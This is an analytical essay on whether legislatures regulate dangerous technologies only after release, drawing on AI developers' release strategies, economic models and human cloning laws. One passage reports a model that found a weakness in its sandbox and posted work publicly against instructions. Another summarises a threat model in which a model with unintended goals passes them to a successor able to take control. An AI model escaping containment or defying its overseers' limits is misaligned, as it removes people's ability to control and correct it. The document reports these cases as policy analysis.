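# Must a Dangerous Technology Be Available Before Lawmakers Act? Release, Restriction and Policy Response in AI

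## What the argument claims

The availability argument is the claim that lawmakers act on a technology only once people outside its maker can use it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the claim bears on what a laboratory does when it finds that its newest model can do something dangerous, such as cloning a voice or breaking into computer networks. The laboratory can keep quiet, announce the finding but withhold the model, show officials the model at work without handing it over, let a small group of vetted organisations use it, or sell it to everyone. Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, faced this decision in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found critical faults in every widely used operating system and web browser, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*.

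People who accept the availability argument think legislators will not write rules for an AI system until they see it in use. They expect that announcing a system without releasing it would lead to discussion but no law, so a developer who wants rules has a reason to release it. Opponents answer that an announcement can be enough, and point to human cloning, which several countries banned before anyone could do it.

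### Three separate claims

The dispute mixes three claims, any one of which can be true while the other two are false. The descriptive claim is that lawmakers do not act before a technology is available. The strategic claim is that developers should therefore release a dangerous capability, at least in part to make lawmakers act. The normative claim is that lawmakers are right to wait.

Even if lawmakers do wait until a dangerous technology is available, a developer could still be wrong to release it, because the harm done before a law arrives might outweigh the harm the law later prevents. Availability might also be necessary for legislation but far from sufficient. In June 2024, eighteen months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public, Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported the complaint that no regulatory action in the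 United States yet restricted conduct that could lead to existential harm. A developer that releases a dangerous system to prompt legislation creates the risk immediately, but the legislation may take years. If the developer releases open weights, meaning trained parameters that anyone can download, it cannot withdraw the system once a law passes.

The strategic claim can also be true even if the descriptive one is false. Some legislatures may act on warnings alone, while others may still pass faster or better-informed laws after hands-on use of the technology. This version of the argument requires only that access helps.

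A count of past laws can't settle the normative claim, because a legislature can act early and be wrong to do so. The Washington Times (2024) published an argument of this kind about radio. In 1927 Congress passed the Radio Act, which required broadcasts to serve the public interest. That requirement grew into the fairness doctrine, which was meant to balance viewpoints but, on this account, chilled speech for decades. However, radio was already in use by 1927, so the example supports waiting until lawmakers understand a technology, which may be long after people can use it. By contrast, the policy experts in Roll Call's report wanted Congress to act before AI systems advanced any further.

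The strength of the descriptive claim also depends on its wording. Human cloning is enough to refute the claim that lawmakers never act before a technology is available. The claim that they seldom do is consistent with that case, and testing it requires a fair sample of technologies, including ones that nobody regulated. A law that follows a release is weak evidence for either version until one has ruled out other causes, such as years of mounting warnings.

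### Measuring availability and response

Much of the disagreement comes from using the words "available" and "act" loosely, so it helps to define a scale for each. The first scale describes how available a capability is to people outside the organisation that made it.

| Level | What people outside the maker have |
|---|---|
| Idea | A theory or forecast that someone could build it |
| Announcement | A public statement that it exists, with no access |
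| Demonstration | Sight of it at work, with no means of using it |
| Gated access | Use by vetted people or organisations only |
| General release | Use by anyone, as a service or as a download |
| Incident | Real harm, or a real breach, that the capability has caused |

For the availability argument, the important distinction is between demonstration and gated access, because outsiders first use the capability under gated access. A statute that followed gated access would fit the argument's wording, but it would lend little support to the common version, in which voters must encounter a technology in daily life before politicians care. Under staged release, a developer publishes weaker versions first and stronger ones later, watching for misuse in between, so one family of models can be at several levels of availability at once.

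An incident comes last in the table because it is the most tangible evidence of danger, but it can happen before a model is released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model in limited internal use that staff had told to post results only to an internal Slack channel. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its work to a public code repository, where outsiders saw it even though they had no access to the model.

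The second scale ranks official reactions from weak to strong. A statement or hearing is the weakest, since it binds nobody. Executive action covers orders and agency measures under a government's existing powers. It can come quickly, but a later government can often withdraw it just as quickly. A statute needs a legislative majority and stays in force until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. Enforcement means a regulator, prosecutor or court applies a rule to an actual party. The scale does not describe a fixed order of events, because officials sometimes enforce an old law against a new technology without a new statute.

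Together, the scales make the availability argument specific enough to check. The claim that no legislature holds a hearing before gated access is far easier to refute than the claim that none passes a statute before then. People may cite the same events for and against the argument, with one side pointing to a hearing and the other to the lack of a statute.

### Two opposite uses of restricted release

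A developer may restrict a capability for either of two policy reasons. It may give only a few people access, or a demonstration, so that officials take the capability seriously and legislate sooner. Or it may withhold the capability until rules and defences exist. These reasons conflict because the first calls for some access before the law is in place.

OpenAI showed policymakers Voice Engine, a model that imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording, but withheld it from wide release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, the demonstrations to "global policymakers at the highest levels" began in the summer of 2023 and were part of the company's deployment strategy. When OpenAI announced the model publicly in March 2024, it offered early testers a preview but declined to release it widely, citing the danger of misuse in an election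 year (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's *Navigating the challenges and opportunities of synthetic voices* says the company aimed to start a dialogue about how society could adapt, and to decide on wider release afterwards. GZERO Media's *That robot sounds just like you* describes the announcement as feeling less like a product launch than a "warning shot". It may have been partly both, because OpenAI had applied to trademark the name just over a week earlier.

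The two uses depend on different facts about lawmakers. If legislatures never act before a technology is available, holding it back until rules exist cannot work, because the developer and the legislature would each be waiting for the other. If an announcement is enough to make lawmakers act, a developer who grants access to prompt them is taking an unnecessary risk. Gated access seems to offer a way out of the deadlock, but only if officials respond to use by a select few as they would to use by the public.

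### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI has made the best-known case that releasing AI systems helps prepare for rules on them. It calls this practice "iterative deployment", which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems, learning from how people use each one, and adjusting the next. OpenAI was already using the phrase in the November 2022 post that launched ChatGPT, where it tied the practice to safety lessons from earlier models such as GPT-3 and Codex.

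Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was making the argument about policymakers by January 2023. He told the journalist Connie Loizos that it was most responsible to release the technology very gradually, so that institutions and policymakers would be "feeling the technology" early instead of meeting a very powerful system all at once. In the same interview, recorded in *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he admitted that the reaction to ChatGPT had confused him. He recalled that developers had been able to use the underlying model through OpenAI's programming interface for about ten months before the launch. If he was right, the launch changed the model's ease of use much more than its formal availability, which is a difficulty for anyone who assumes that political attention begins when a technology becomes available.

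The fullest early statement of the argument is OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition was better than a sudden one because it would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the systems, experience their benefits and drawbacks in person, adapt the economy and "put regulation in place". It added that planning in a vacuum was very difficult because experts had mostly been wrong about the path of AI. Later that year, OpenAI presented the same passage to a US government audience in material that the Department of Energy (2023) published.

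This is weaker than the descriptive claim. OpenAI wrote only that gradual release would give lawmakers time, not that they would do nothing without a release. In the same essay, it even asked for measures that would apply before any release, including independent audits and government insight into training runs above a certain scale. It compared a gradual arrival with a sudden one. Detlaf's *An Interesting Quote from Sam Altman* reproduces a remark to The Atlantic in which Altman made the same comparison. He said OpenAI could have spent five more years building in private and emerged with something "jaw-dropping", but the public would have had no chance to prepare. Gradual release is easy to justify when the alternative is secrecy. But a developer could also announce or demonstrate a capability and keep it closed, and neither the essay nor the remark explains why that would prepare lawmakers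 less well.

OpenAI came closer to the descriptive claim in April 2023, when *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) said that iterative deployment had brought stakeholders into the debate more effectively than if they had lacked "firsthand experience" of the tools. This comparison can be tested, but OpenAI offered no evidence for it. In Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), Altman told students that more capable models would need to be released in smaller steps, partly so that stakeholders could negotiate the rules.

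In 2025, *How we think about safety and alignment* no longer listed time to pass regulation among OpenAI's reasons for iterative deployment. The reasons it gave were what deployment teaches about safety and misuse, the time it gives society to adapt, and the benefits it gives people. OpenAI also allowed that it might one day limit a risky model to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. By July 2026, in its account of the model that escaped its sandbox, OpenAI was using "iterative deployment" to mean limited and monitored use inside the company, with the power to pause, and it gave no policy reason.

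### The charge of rationalisation

Critics suspect that OpenAI released its products for commercial reasons and came up with public-spirited reasons later. In an early example, a writer at Hypergrid Business (2023) wondered whether Altman was attempting "damage control" when he called for slow and careful release after releasing ChatGPT without warning.

The known facts about the launch give the charge some support. Willison (2023) quoted a press account in which OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and the product passed a million users within five days. A company that expects so small an audience is not planning to shock lawmakers into acting. A quiet launch does fit the milder aim of letting people get used to the technology gradually, and Capital Brief's *From accident to US$86 billion startup* described the purpose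 as drip-feeding public awareness of how advanced AI had become. But that article appeared on the first anniversary of the launch, after OpenAI had been giving this explanation for months, so it is poor evidence of what the company intended in November 2022. Most likely, OpenAI believed in gradual release before ChatGPT but did not foresee the political effect that its defenders now credit to the strategy.

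In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the AI commentator Zvi wrote that the launch mainly caused a surge of spending and interest across the industry, brought OpenAI more capital and attention, and turned the company towards products. He still supported iterative deployment for current models, provided that developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

A sharper dispute followed the 2025 post, in which OpenAI presented its initial refusal to release GPT-2, its 2019 language model, as a product of outdated thinking. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at the company, replied that the staged release of GPT-2 had been iterative deployment all along. He objected to what he saw as a new burden of proof, under which OpenAI would keep releasing models unless those urging caution had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of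 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) includes other objections. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought OpenAI was preparing justifications for future conduct that might not match its past safety standards. He also noted that learning from releases works best when each model differs little from the last, which may not be true of OpenAI's models. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, saw the post as part of a wider effort to minimise government oversight, which, if true, makes it very unlikely that the company was releasing models in order to bring about regulation.

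The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, criticized OpenAI's reasoning but not its motive. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI argued that uncertainty about whether superintelligence would kill everyone is a reason to wait before building it, whereas OpenAI had treated uncertainty as a reason to learn by deploying.

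A company's theory of how lawmakers behave can be convenient for it and still be correct. But because the company has an interest in the conclusion, its word is weak evidence. OpenAI has also tried to influence policy through written proposals, not only through releases. It opened one set of proposals, reposted as *OpenAI industrial policy for the intelligence age*, by saying that it wanted to "kick-start" a public conversation.

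Zvi's condition is a fairer test of sincerity than guesses about what executives were thinking in 2022. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 essay that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, but it set no threshold. In 2026, after seeing unwanted behaviour, it paused internal access to its long-running model on safety grounds, without waiting for lawmakers to act. It restored limited access once it had built new safeguards.

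## Theories of why lawmakers act early or late

Political scientists have long studied why legislatures leave an issue alone for years and then pass a law on it within months. Their main theories start from the fact that a legislature can deal with only a few issues at a time, so a new issue must get lawmakers' attention before they can act on it. If these theories are right, releasing a dangerous technology affects lawmakers only to the extent that it draws more attention than an announcement or a demonstration would.

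### Attention and policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known of these theories, the Multiple Streams Framework, in 1984. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), he built on the "garbage can" theory of organisations, in which problems, solutions and opportunities to decide exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon described three streams that run through politics at the same time. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as something government should address. In the policy stream, specialists develop possible solutions, often long before any politician wants one. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in public mood and pressure from organised interests. Major change becomes possible when all three meet in a "policy window", a short period when policymakers notice a problem,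 have a workable solution and have a motive to adopt it.

In Kingdon's framework, a problem must get lawmakers' attention before they act, but the technology does not have to be available. He thought that most problems need a push to reach people in government, such as a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. An announcement could serve as a symbol. Personal experience is close to what Altman meant by policymakers "feeling the technology", but officials can get it from a demonstration or gated access, without a public release.

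The idea of a window also helps explain why a release may produce no law. Most windows close unused. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), attention often shifts suddenly to another problem before policymakers can consider options from scratch, so someone may need to prepare solutions in advance. A developer that releases a dangerous model to open a window will therefore achieve little if nobody has drafted a bill. An early announcement gives people time to draft one, although attention may have moved on by the time they finish.

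A weakness of the framework is that it can fit almost any outcome in hindsight. A researcher can conclude that the streams met if a law passed, or that one of them was missing if no law did. To test the framework on AI, the researcher would have to record before a release whether a draft bill and a willing majority existed.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policy on a subject barely changes for long periods and then shifts abruptly, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the shifts come from greater attention, especially negative attention that changes an issue's "policy image", or how people generally understand it. This theory does not require a technology to be available before lawmakers act, either. It even gives a reason to doubt that an ordinary product launch will lead to regulation, because a product that millions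 of people enjoy may improve the image of the technology behind it.

Birkland's *After Disaster* studies the events that trigger attention, using earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The slides define a focusing event as one that is harmful or potentially harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to the public and to elites almost simultaneously. Since potential harm is enough, the announcement of a dangerous capability can qualify. A private demonstration to officials, such as OpenAI's early Voice Engine briefings, cannot, because the public does not learn of it at the time. A general release does not always qualify, because a launch that alarms nobody and spreads gradually is not a sudden event.

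However, Birkland's cases are narrower than the definition. All four kinds of disaster do visible physical damage, and oil tankers and nuclear reactors were in use for years before the accidents that made them notorious. These cases can't show that an announcement alone moves lawmakers as a disaster does. They also mainly concern the political agenda, and an issue can reach the agenda and get a hearing without leading to a statute. The definition doesn't specify how many extra bills or laws follow a focusing event, so that has to be measured.

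### Early ignorance and late control

Lawmakers can pay attention to a technology and still not know what rules to write. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, society can control it easily but doesn't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

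*Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?* gives two examples of how little people know early on about where a technology will lead. When the Curies discovered radium in 1898, nobody could have foreseen the nuclear bomb. When ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, began operating in 1969, Congress had no reason to legislate against the online circulation of child abuse images. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives an example of how hard late control can be. It suggests that once secondary schools have adopted AI chatbots, withdrawing them may be impossible, even if they turn out to harm learning.

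Both sides of the dispute over availability can appeal to Collingridge's dilemma. Supporters of release can say that a law written before anyone uses a technology will regulate the wrong thing. Opponents can say that general release uses up the period when the technology is still easy to control, and that publishing open weights ends that period at once.

The dilemma is less severe when people can foresee the danger from what the technology does. People could predict, without watching the public use Voice Engine, that a convincing copy of someone's voice would help fraudsters. The dilemma is also less severe if lawmakers can learn about a technology while its developer can still withdraw it. Whether they can depends partly on which institution is doing the learning.

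### Courts and legislatures

*Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?* (2019) compares how expensive it is for courts and legislatures to get information. Courts get facts for free, because people who bring lawsuits supply evidence in return for a decision. Few people volunteer such facts to a legislature, and those who do usually represent interest groups, whose accounts are often skewed. Legislatures are better placed to forecast, because they can fund research that no litigant would pay for. A person with emphysema who is suing a tobacco company for £50,000 will not pay £100,000 for a study of how cigarette prices affect deaths from lung cancer, however useful it would be to everyone else, but Parliament can commission the study with public money.

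The article then divides new technologies into "risky" and "uncertain" ones. People know what kind of harm a risky technology can cause, but not how often. If a cheaper car engine sometimes explodes, for example, manufacturers can sell it, accidents will lead to lawsuits, and courts will learn the causes and costs as they decide the cases. Nobody can name the harm from an uncertain technology in advance, so society has to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. The article assigns that decision to legislatures, because elected bodies exist to combine the preferences of many people.

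On this account, courts depend on a technology being available, and usually on an incident as well, because they learn from disputes over harm that has already happened. A legislature can order a study at any time, so the availability argument describes judge-made law better than it describes statutes. It may still describe most regulation in practice because, according to the article, most innovations need no prior approval, and societies usually regulate a technology only after discovering that it is dangerous.

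Learning from lawsuits works for car engines because accidents are separate and fairly small, and the people responsible can usually compensate the victims. It would work badly for an AI system that could disable a hospital network or a power grid, because the first case might be a catastrophe. The article also concedes that lawmakers can't reliably sort inventions into "uncertain" and "risky" at the start. The internet moved from "uncertain" to "risky" as its misuses became familiar.

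### Models of a regulator who is still learning

Economists have turned Collingridge's dilemma into mathematical models. In these models, an imaginary regulator who wants the best result for society decides how fast a technology should spread while its dangers are unknown. The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how the regulator learns.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a disastrous use. If it does, the damage is proportional to the technology's power, and some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. The planner becomes more confident that the technology is safe with each year without a disaster. A sector should switch once its immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the current chance of a disaster,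 multiplied by the chance that the sector could not switch back and by the damage and lost output that would follow.

The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever come, an average wait of 20 years if it does, and a one-in-two chance that a sector cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever come would fall to about 8 percent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption here because the potential damage also grows faster, and because a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large future gains. When the possible damage is small relative to a sector's output, faster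 improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. One remedy is a pre-emptive law that bans the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough. The planner can know when to lift the ban because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the risk at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept in their conclusion that early use might speed up learning.

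In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) made the opposite assumption. His model has two periods, and the planner can see evidence of harm in the first period only if people use the technology. If the technology is harmful, the probability of seeing that evidence equals the rate of adoption. Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each period, d the larger damage it does if the technology is harmful, μ the probability that it is harmful, and δ the weight the planner gives the second period. Full adoption is worth b − μd in the first period. It also reveals whether the technology is harmful, so the planner can stop if it is and continue otherwise, which adds δ(1 − μ)b. If the total is positive, adoption is worthwhile even when the planner expects a loss in the first period.

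This is a formal version of OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. The result is strongest when the planner can reverse adoption. If adoption is irreversible, the planner must keep bearing any harm it discovers. Gans finds that full adoption is then best only if harm seems unlikely, partial adoption is best at intermediate probabilities of harm, and no adoption is best at high ones. A service that its developer can switch off is closer to the reversible case, while open weights are closer to the irreversible one.

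*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, models a limited test as a middle option between no use and universal use. A developer can offer an AI system to a few users in one period, then release it to everyone in the next or withdraw it. The developer is more optimistic than society about the harm to others and bears only part of that harm. The test is more likely to produce useful information as more people take part, up to a number at which it is certain to do so.

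In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the regulator should allow immediate release if uncertainty about harm is low. If uncertainty is high, the regulator should cap the number of users, review the results, and then approve or forbid wider release. An unsupervised developer would give the system to too many people in the first period and sometimes sell a system that does more harm than good. Ordinary taxes do not solve the problem in the model, because an optimistic developer underestimates the damages it will have to pay later. If the regulator instead bases the tax on the developer's stated beliefs, the developer has an incentive to feign pessimism to pay less.

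The paper quotes Altman's view that the only way to deal properly with the risks of AI is to "ship product and learn". In the paper's model, releasing the product to a small group can be enough to learn from. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as an example of the limited testing they had predicted. They also mention regulatory "sandboxes", in which financial firms test products on a few customers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the approach in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted it.

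The number of users a test needs depends on the danger. A few specialists may be able to find out whether an AI model can break into a network, but its effects on elections or children's learning might appear only after millions of people have used it. The theoretical model supports gradual public release more strongly for harms that appear only at scale. When a first release is irreversible, the theoretical model treats the first period as final, so there is no test and the regulator allows or forbids release based on what it already believes. In practice, a developer can test an AI model with vetted users before publishing the weights.

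All three models describe a regulator who acts as soon as the evidence justifies it. They show how much lawmakers could learn at different levels of availability, but not whether a real legislature would act on what it learned.

### Who obtains a withheld capability

Withholding a capability delays access to it only until someone else develops or steals it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this delay for AI systems useful in both attack and defence, comparing four policies: permanent controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost none. The model assumes that skilled attackers and ordinary defenders each obtain a substitute for a withheld system after a random delay, for example by stealing it or using a similarly capable foreign one. Restriction gives attackers the advantage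 in access if and only if they tend to find substitutes faster than defenders do.

That alone does not make release the better choice, because release also helps unskilled attackers who would otherwise have had nothing, and nobody can recall the weights. In a simplified version of the model, release can be better than control if skilled attackers find substitutes quickly enough. But release may be worse no matter how quickly they do so if misuse by unskilled attackers is severe. It may also be better even when skilled attackers are slow to find substitutes, provided the benefits of access are large.

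A head start helps defenders only if they act in time. Suppose defenders put protections in place at a yearly rate m, attackers find a substitute for the restricted technology at a yearly rate s, and public release follows after t years. The probability that the defenders finish first is m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t)). With m = 0.5 and s = 4, a one-year head start gives defenders about an 11 percent chance of finishing first, and an unlimited one barely raises that chance. The length of a restricted release is therefore a poor measure of the protection it gives.

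Under Commey's baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of about 1.7 years, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. He then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6 percent of them, the defenders' head start in 31.3 percent, permanent control in 18.3 percent and almost unrestricted weights in 6.8 percent. These percentages depend heavily on the range of assumptions he allowed, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Permanent control did best in 7.7 percent of cases when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3 percent when he widened them.

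Commey's model has no legislature. In the model, the delay gives defenders time to repair their systems, whereas the availability argument concerns the time lawmakers need. Lawmakers who want to act first face a similar race, though, because they must pass a law before a rival reproduces the capability.

### The gap between internal and public models

A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally. The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*, written about four months after Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally, argues that this can leave society unable to react. It recommends against delaying public deployment unless the developer also slows development and internal use.

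*Beware delaying public deployment* considers a company that uses its newest model to do AI research and build the next one. If the model has goals that nobody intended, or serves only a small group of people, it may pass those goals on to its successor. The successor may be powerful enough to take control once the company releases it, but the post argues that a safety check before public release comes too late because the decisive mistake has already happened. Meanwhile, the public and most officials see only older models, so they underestimate how quickly the technology is advancing. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario the post uses as an illustration, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the crucial advances, and this secrecy contributes to the lack of effective action.

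The post therefore criticises laws that tie their requirements to public release. It cites California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a risk report before they deploy a frontier model publicly, and the European Union's AI Act, which attaches duties to placing powerful models on the EU market. The post argues that such rules can widen the gap if they delay release while internal use continues.

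The author acknowledges several objections to public release. Delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, particularly for the first models with a real chance of enabling a catastrophe. Public release also lets competitors use a model for their own research or train on its outputs, which speeds up the whole field and shortens the leader's advantage. Delaying release might be a first step towards slower development. The author still leans towards release but is "far from confident".

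The argument is more convincing about internal use than about lawmakers. *AI 2027* is a scenario, so it can illustrate a failure to react but is not evidence that one would happen. If the problem is that officials and the public do not know what a laboratory has built, the laboratory could tell them, or a law could require it to report its internal models. The author responds that full public deployment helps people understand what a model can do and makes society aware of it, and guesses that limited access for outside partners would miss most of these benefits. This is a plausible view of how people form impressions of a new technology, but the post does not compare countries or models to support it.

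### An invented example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations interact. A laboratory has a dangerous capability and can either release it or announce it without releasing it. After a release, a law passes at a yearly rate r, so the average wait is 1/r years. After an announcement, a law passes at a slower rate a, while a rival reproduces the withheld capability and releases it at a yearly rate q. Each year that the capability is available without a law causes h units of harm, or g times h if it becomes available later through the rival. The factor g is above 1 if the later version is more powerful or surprises society, as the argument about the internal gap suggests. It is below 1 if people have used the time to prepare.

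If the laboratory releases the capability, the expected harm is h/r. If the laboratory withholds it, either the law or the rival comes first. The law comes first with probability a/(q + a), in which case there is no harm. The rival comes first with probability q/(q + a), and the expected harm from that point is g × h/r. The expected harm from withholding is therefore g × q/(q + a) × h/r.

With r = 0.5, a = 0.1, q = 0.5 and h = 10, release leads to a loss of 20 units. Withholding leads to a loss of 16.7 units if g = 1, but 25 if g = 1.5. The losses are equal when g = 1 + a/q, which is 1.2 here. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

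| Assumptions | Cost of release | Cost of withholding | Break-even g |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case, g = 1 | 20 | 16.7 | 1.2 |
| Later harm is worse, g = 1.5 | 20 | 25 | 1.2 |
| Later harm is worse, slower rival, q = 0.1 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| Later harm is worse, gated access raises a to 0.3 | 20 | 18.8 | 1.6 |
| Later harm is worse, announcements never work, a = 0 | 20 | 30 | 1 |

The break-even value does not depend on r, because lawmakers would respond just as quickly to the rival's later release. A fast response therefore cannot by itself justify a release. Under the strictest form of the availability argument, an announcement never leads to a law. Even then, releasing the capability is better only if the harm would be worse later than now. The fourth row shows how gated access could help if vetted users cause no harm and lawmakers respond to those users' experience.

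The example treats the yearly chance of a law as constant, although political attention comes in bursts. It assumes that any law ends the harm at once, which is unrealistic for open weights that people have already downloaded. It also assumes that the law covers the rival, who may be in another country. It counts harm in ten years as heavily as harm today, and discounting future harm would favour withholding. It leaves out the damage a badly written law could do, and the possibility that a withheld model leaks or causes an incident inside the laboratory.

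The largest omission is the good that release might do. Commey's model includes the benefits people get from using an AI system and the protection defenders build with it, and both can change which policy is best. If earlier access were worth 5 units in the first case, the net harm of release would fall from 20 to 15, and withholding, at 16.7, would be worse even with g = 1.

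## Human cloning: bans passed before anyone could do it

Human cloning is the usual counterexample to the availability argument, because several legislatures banned it when it was only an idea. More governments acted after scientists announced a cloned sheep in 1997. Almost thirty years later, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human. But the United States Congress never passed a ban, and a British court ruled in 2001 that Parliament's existing law did not cover the technique that had produced the sheep.

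A clone is a genetic copy of another organism. To make Dolly the sheep, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland took an unfertilised egg and replaced its nucleus, which holds almost all of a cell's genetic material, with the nucleus of a cell from an adult sheep. The egg then developed into an embryo without any sperm. British officials call this technique cell nuclear replacement. If a laboratory did the same with human cells, placing the embryo in a woman's womb would be reproductive cloning. Keeping the embryo in a dish for a few days and extracting stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue, would be research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning. The difference between these two uses explains much of what legislatures did.

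### Laws written before Dolly

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978. The Australian state of Victoria responded with the Infertility (Medical Procedures) Act 1984, the first statute in the common-law world to regulate IVF. It banned "cloning" but did not define the word. Parliamentary debates suggest that members meant the production of identical people. But biologists also use the word for copying cells or genes, and by 1987 critics were warning that the ban might cover that ordinary laboratory work too.

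Germany followed in December 1990. The Bundestag's *Act for Protection of Embryos* (1990) sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for anyone who artificially causes a human embryo to develop with the same genetic information as another embryo, a fetus, or a person living or dead. Placing such an embryo in a woman carries the same penalty, and attempts are also crimes. The Act took effect on 1 January 1991, six years before Dolly's birth was announced.

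Britain took longer to prepare its law. In 1982, a committee under Mary Warnock began studying the ethics of IVF and embryo research, and it considered cloning as a future possibility. The resulting *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* forbids anyone to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. It also lists things that no licence can permit, including "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with a nucleus from another embryo or a person.

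These three statutes refute the strict version of the descriptive claim. Human cloning was only an idea, the lowest level on the scale of availability, yet the official reaction in all three legislatures went as far as a statute.

A defender of the availability argument could reasonably reply that none of these laws was about cloning alone. Fertility clinics were already treating patients with IVF, and legislators writing rules for them could easily add a clause on cloning. Victoria took six years after the first IVF birth to pass its Act, and Germany and Britain took twelve. On this reading, lawmakers took up the subject because IVF was available, and banned cloning in the same laws even though it was not. The reply doesn't work for the laws that followed Dolly, several of which dealt only with cloning.

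### The response to Dolly

The birth of Dolly the sheep became public in February 1997. It was the first proof that a mammal could be born from an egg whose nucleus had been replaced with one from an adult cell, but it did not give anyone the means to clone a person.

President Bill Clinton banned the use of federal money for cloning human beings on 4 March 1997, within two weeks of the news, and asked private laboratories not to attempt it. He gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of outside experts, ninety days to report. In June the commission concluded that trying to create a child this way would be morally unacceptable for the time being, mainly because it was unsafe. It recommended a federal statute that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it, and it warned that careless wording could stop useful research. California passed a five-year moratorium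 that autumn. In January 1998 the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, opened for signature a protocol that prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another. The protocol came into force in March 2001 for the countries that had ratified it.

Within a year of the announcement there had been executive action, a state statute and an international treaty, but Congress never enacted a federal statute. In February 1998 the Senate voted 42 to 54 on whether to take up a bill against human cloning, short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. The House of Representatives passed a ban by 265 to 162 in July 2001 and another by 241 to 155 in February 2003, but the Senate passed neither.

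Hardly anyone in Congress defended cloning babies, but members disagreed over cloning embryos for research. The House bills would have made it a crime to create a cloned human embryo for any purpose, including research. Many senators wanted to ban only placing the embryo in a womb. Supporters of the wider ban answered that the narrow one would let laboratories make embryos as long as they destroyed them, and that nobody could police implantation once clinics had cloned embryos. A narrow ban failed in the House in 2007 by 204 to 213.

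In Kingdon's terms, the problem was on the agenda and politicians had a motive to act, but neither of the two rival solutions could pass both chambers. The availability argument does not explain this failure, because lawmakers had paid attention, held repeated votes and agreed that the danger was real. The birth of a cloned child might have broken the deadlock by making the consequences of inaction obvious, but it would not have settled whether an embryo a few days old deserves legal protection, which was the point in dispute.

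### How the British ban failed

The cloning of Dolly exposed two weaknesses in the 1990 Act. The Act specifically banned replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo, but the Roslin scientists had replaced the nucleus of an unfertilised egg. The general licensing rules might still have applied, since they covered the creation of any embryo. But the Act described the embryos it governed as live human embryos "where fertilisation is complete", and nuclear replacement involves no fertilisation.

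The government knew about the difficulty almost at once. In 1997 it took legal advice, as did the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which grants licences. The lawyers thought a court would interpret the Act according to its purpose, which was to control the creation and use of embryos, rather than read it literally. Ministers relied on that advice for four years, treating reproductive cloning as banned because the HFEA would refuse to license it. In December 2000 one minister told the House of Commons that it "is illegal; it will stay illegal" (Hansard, 2000).

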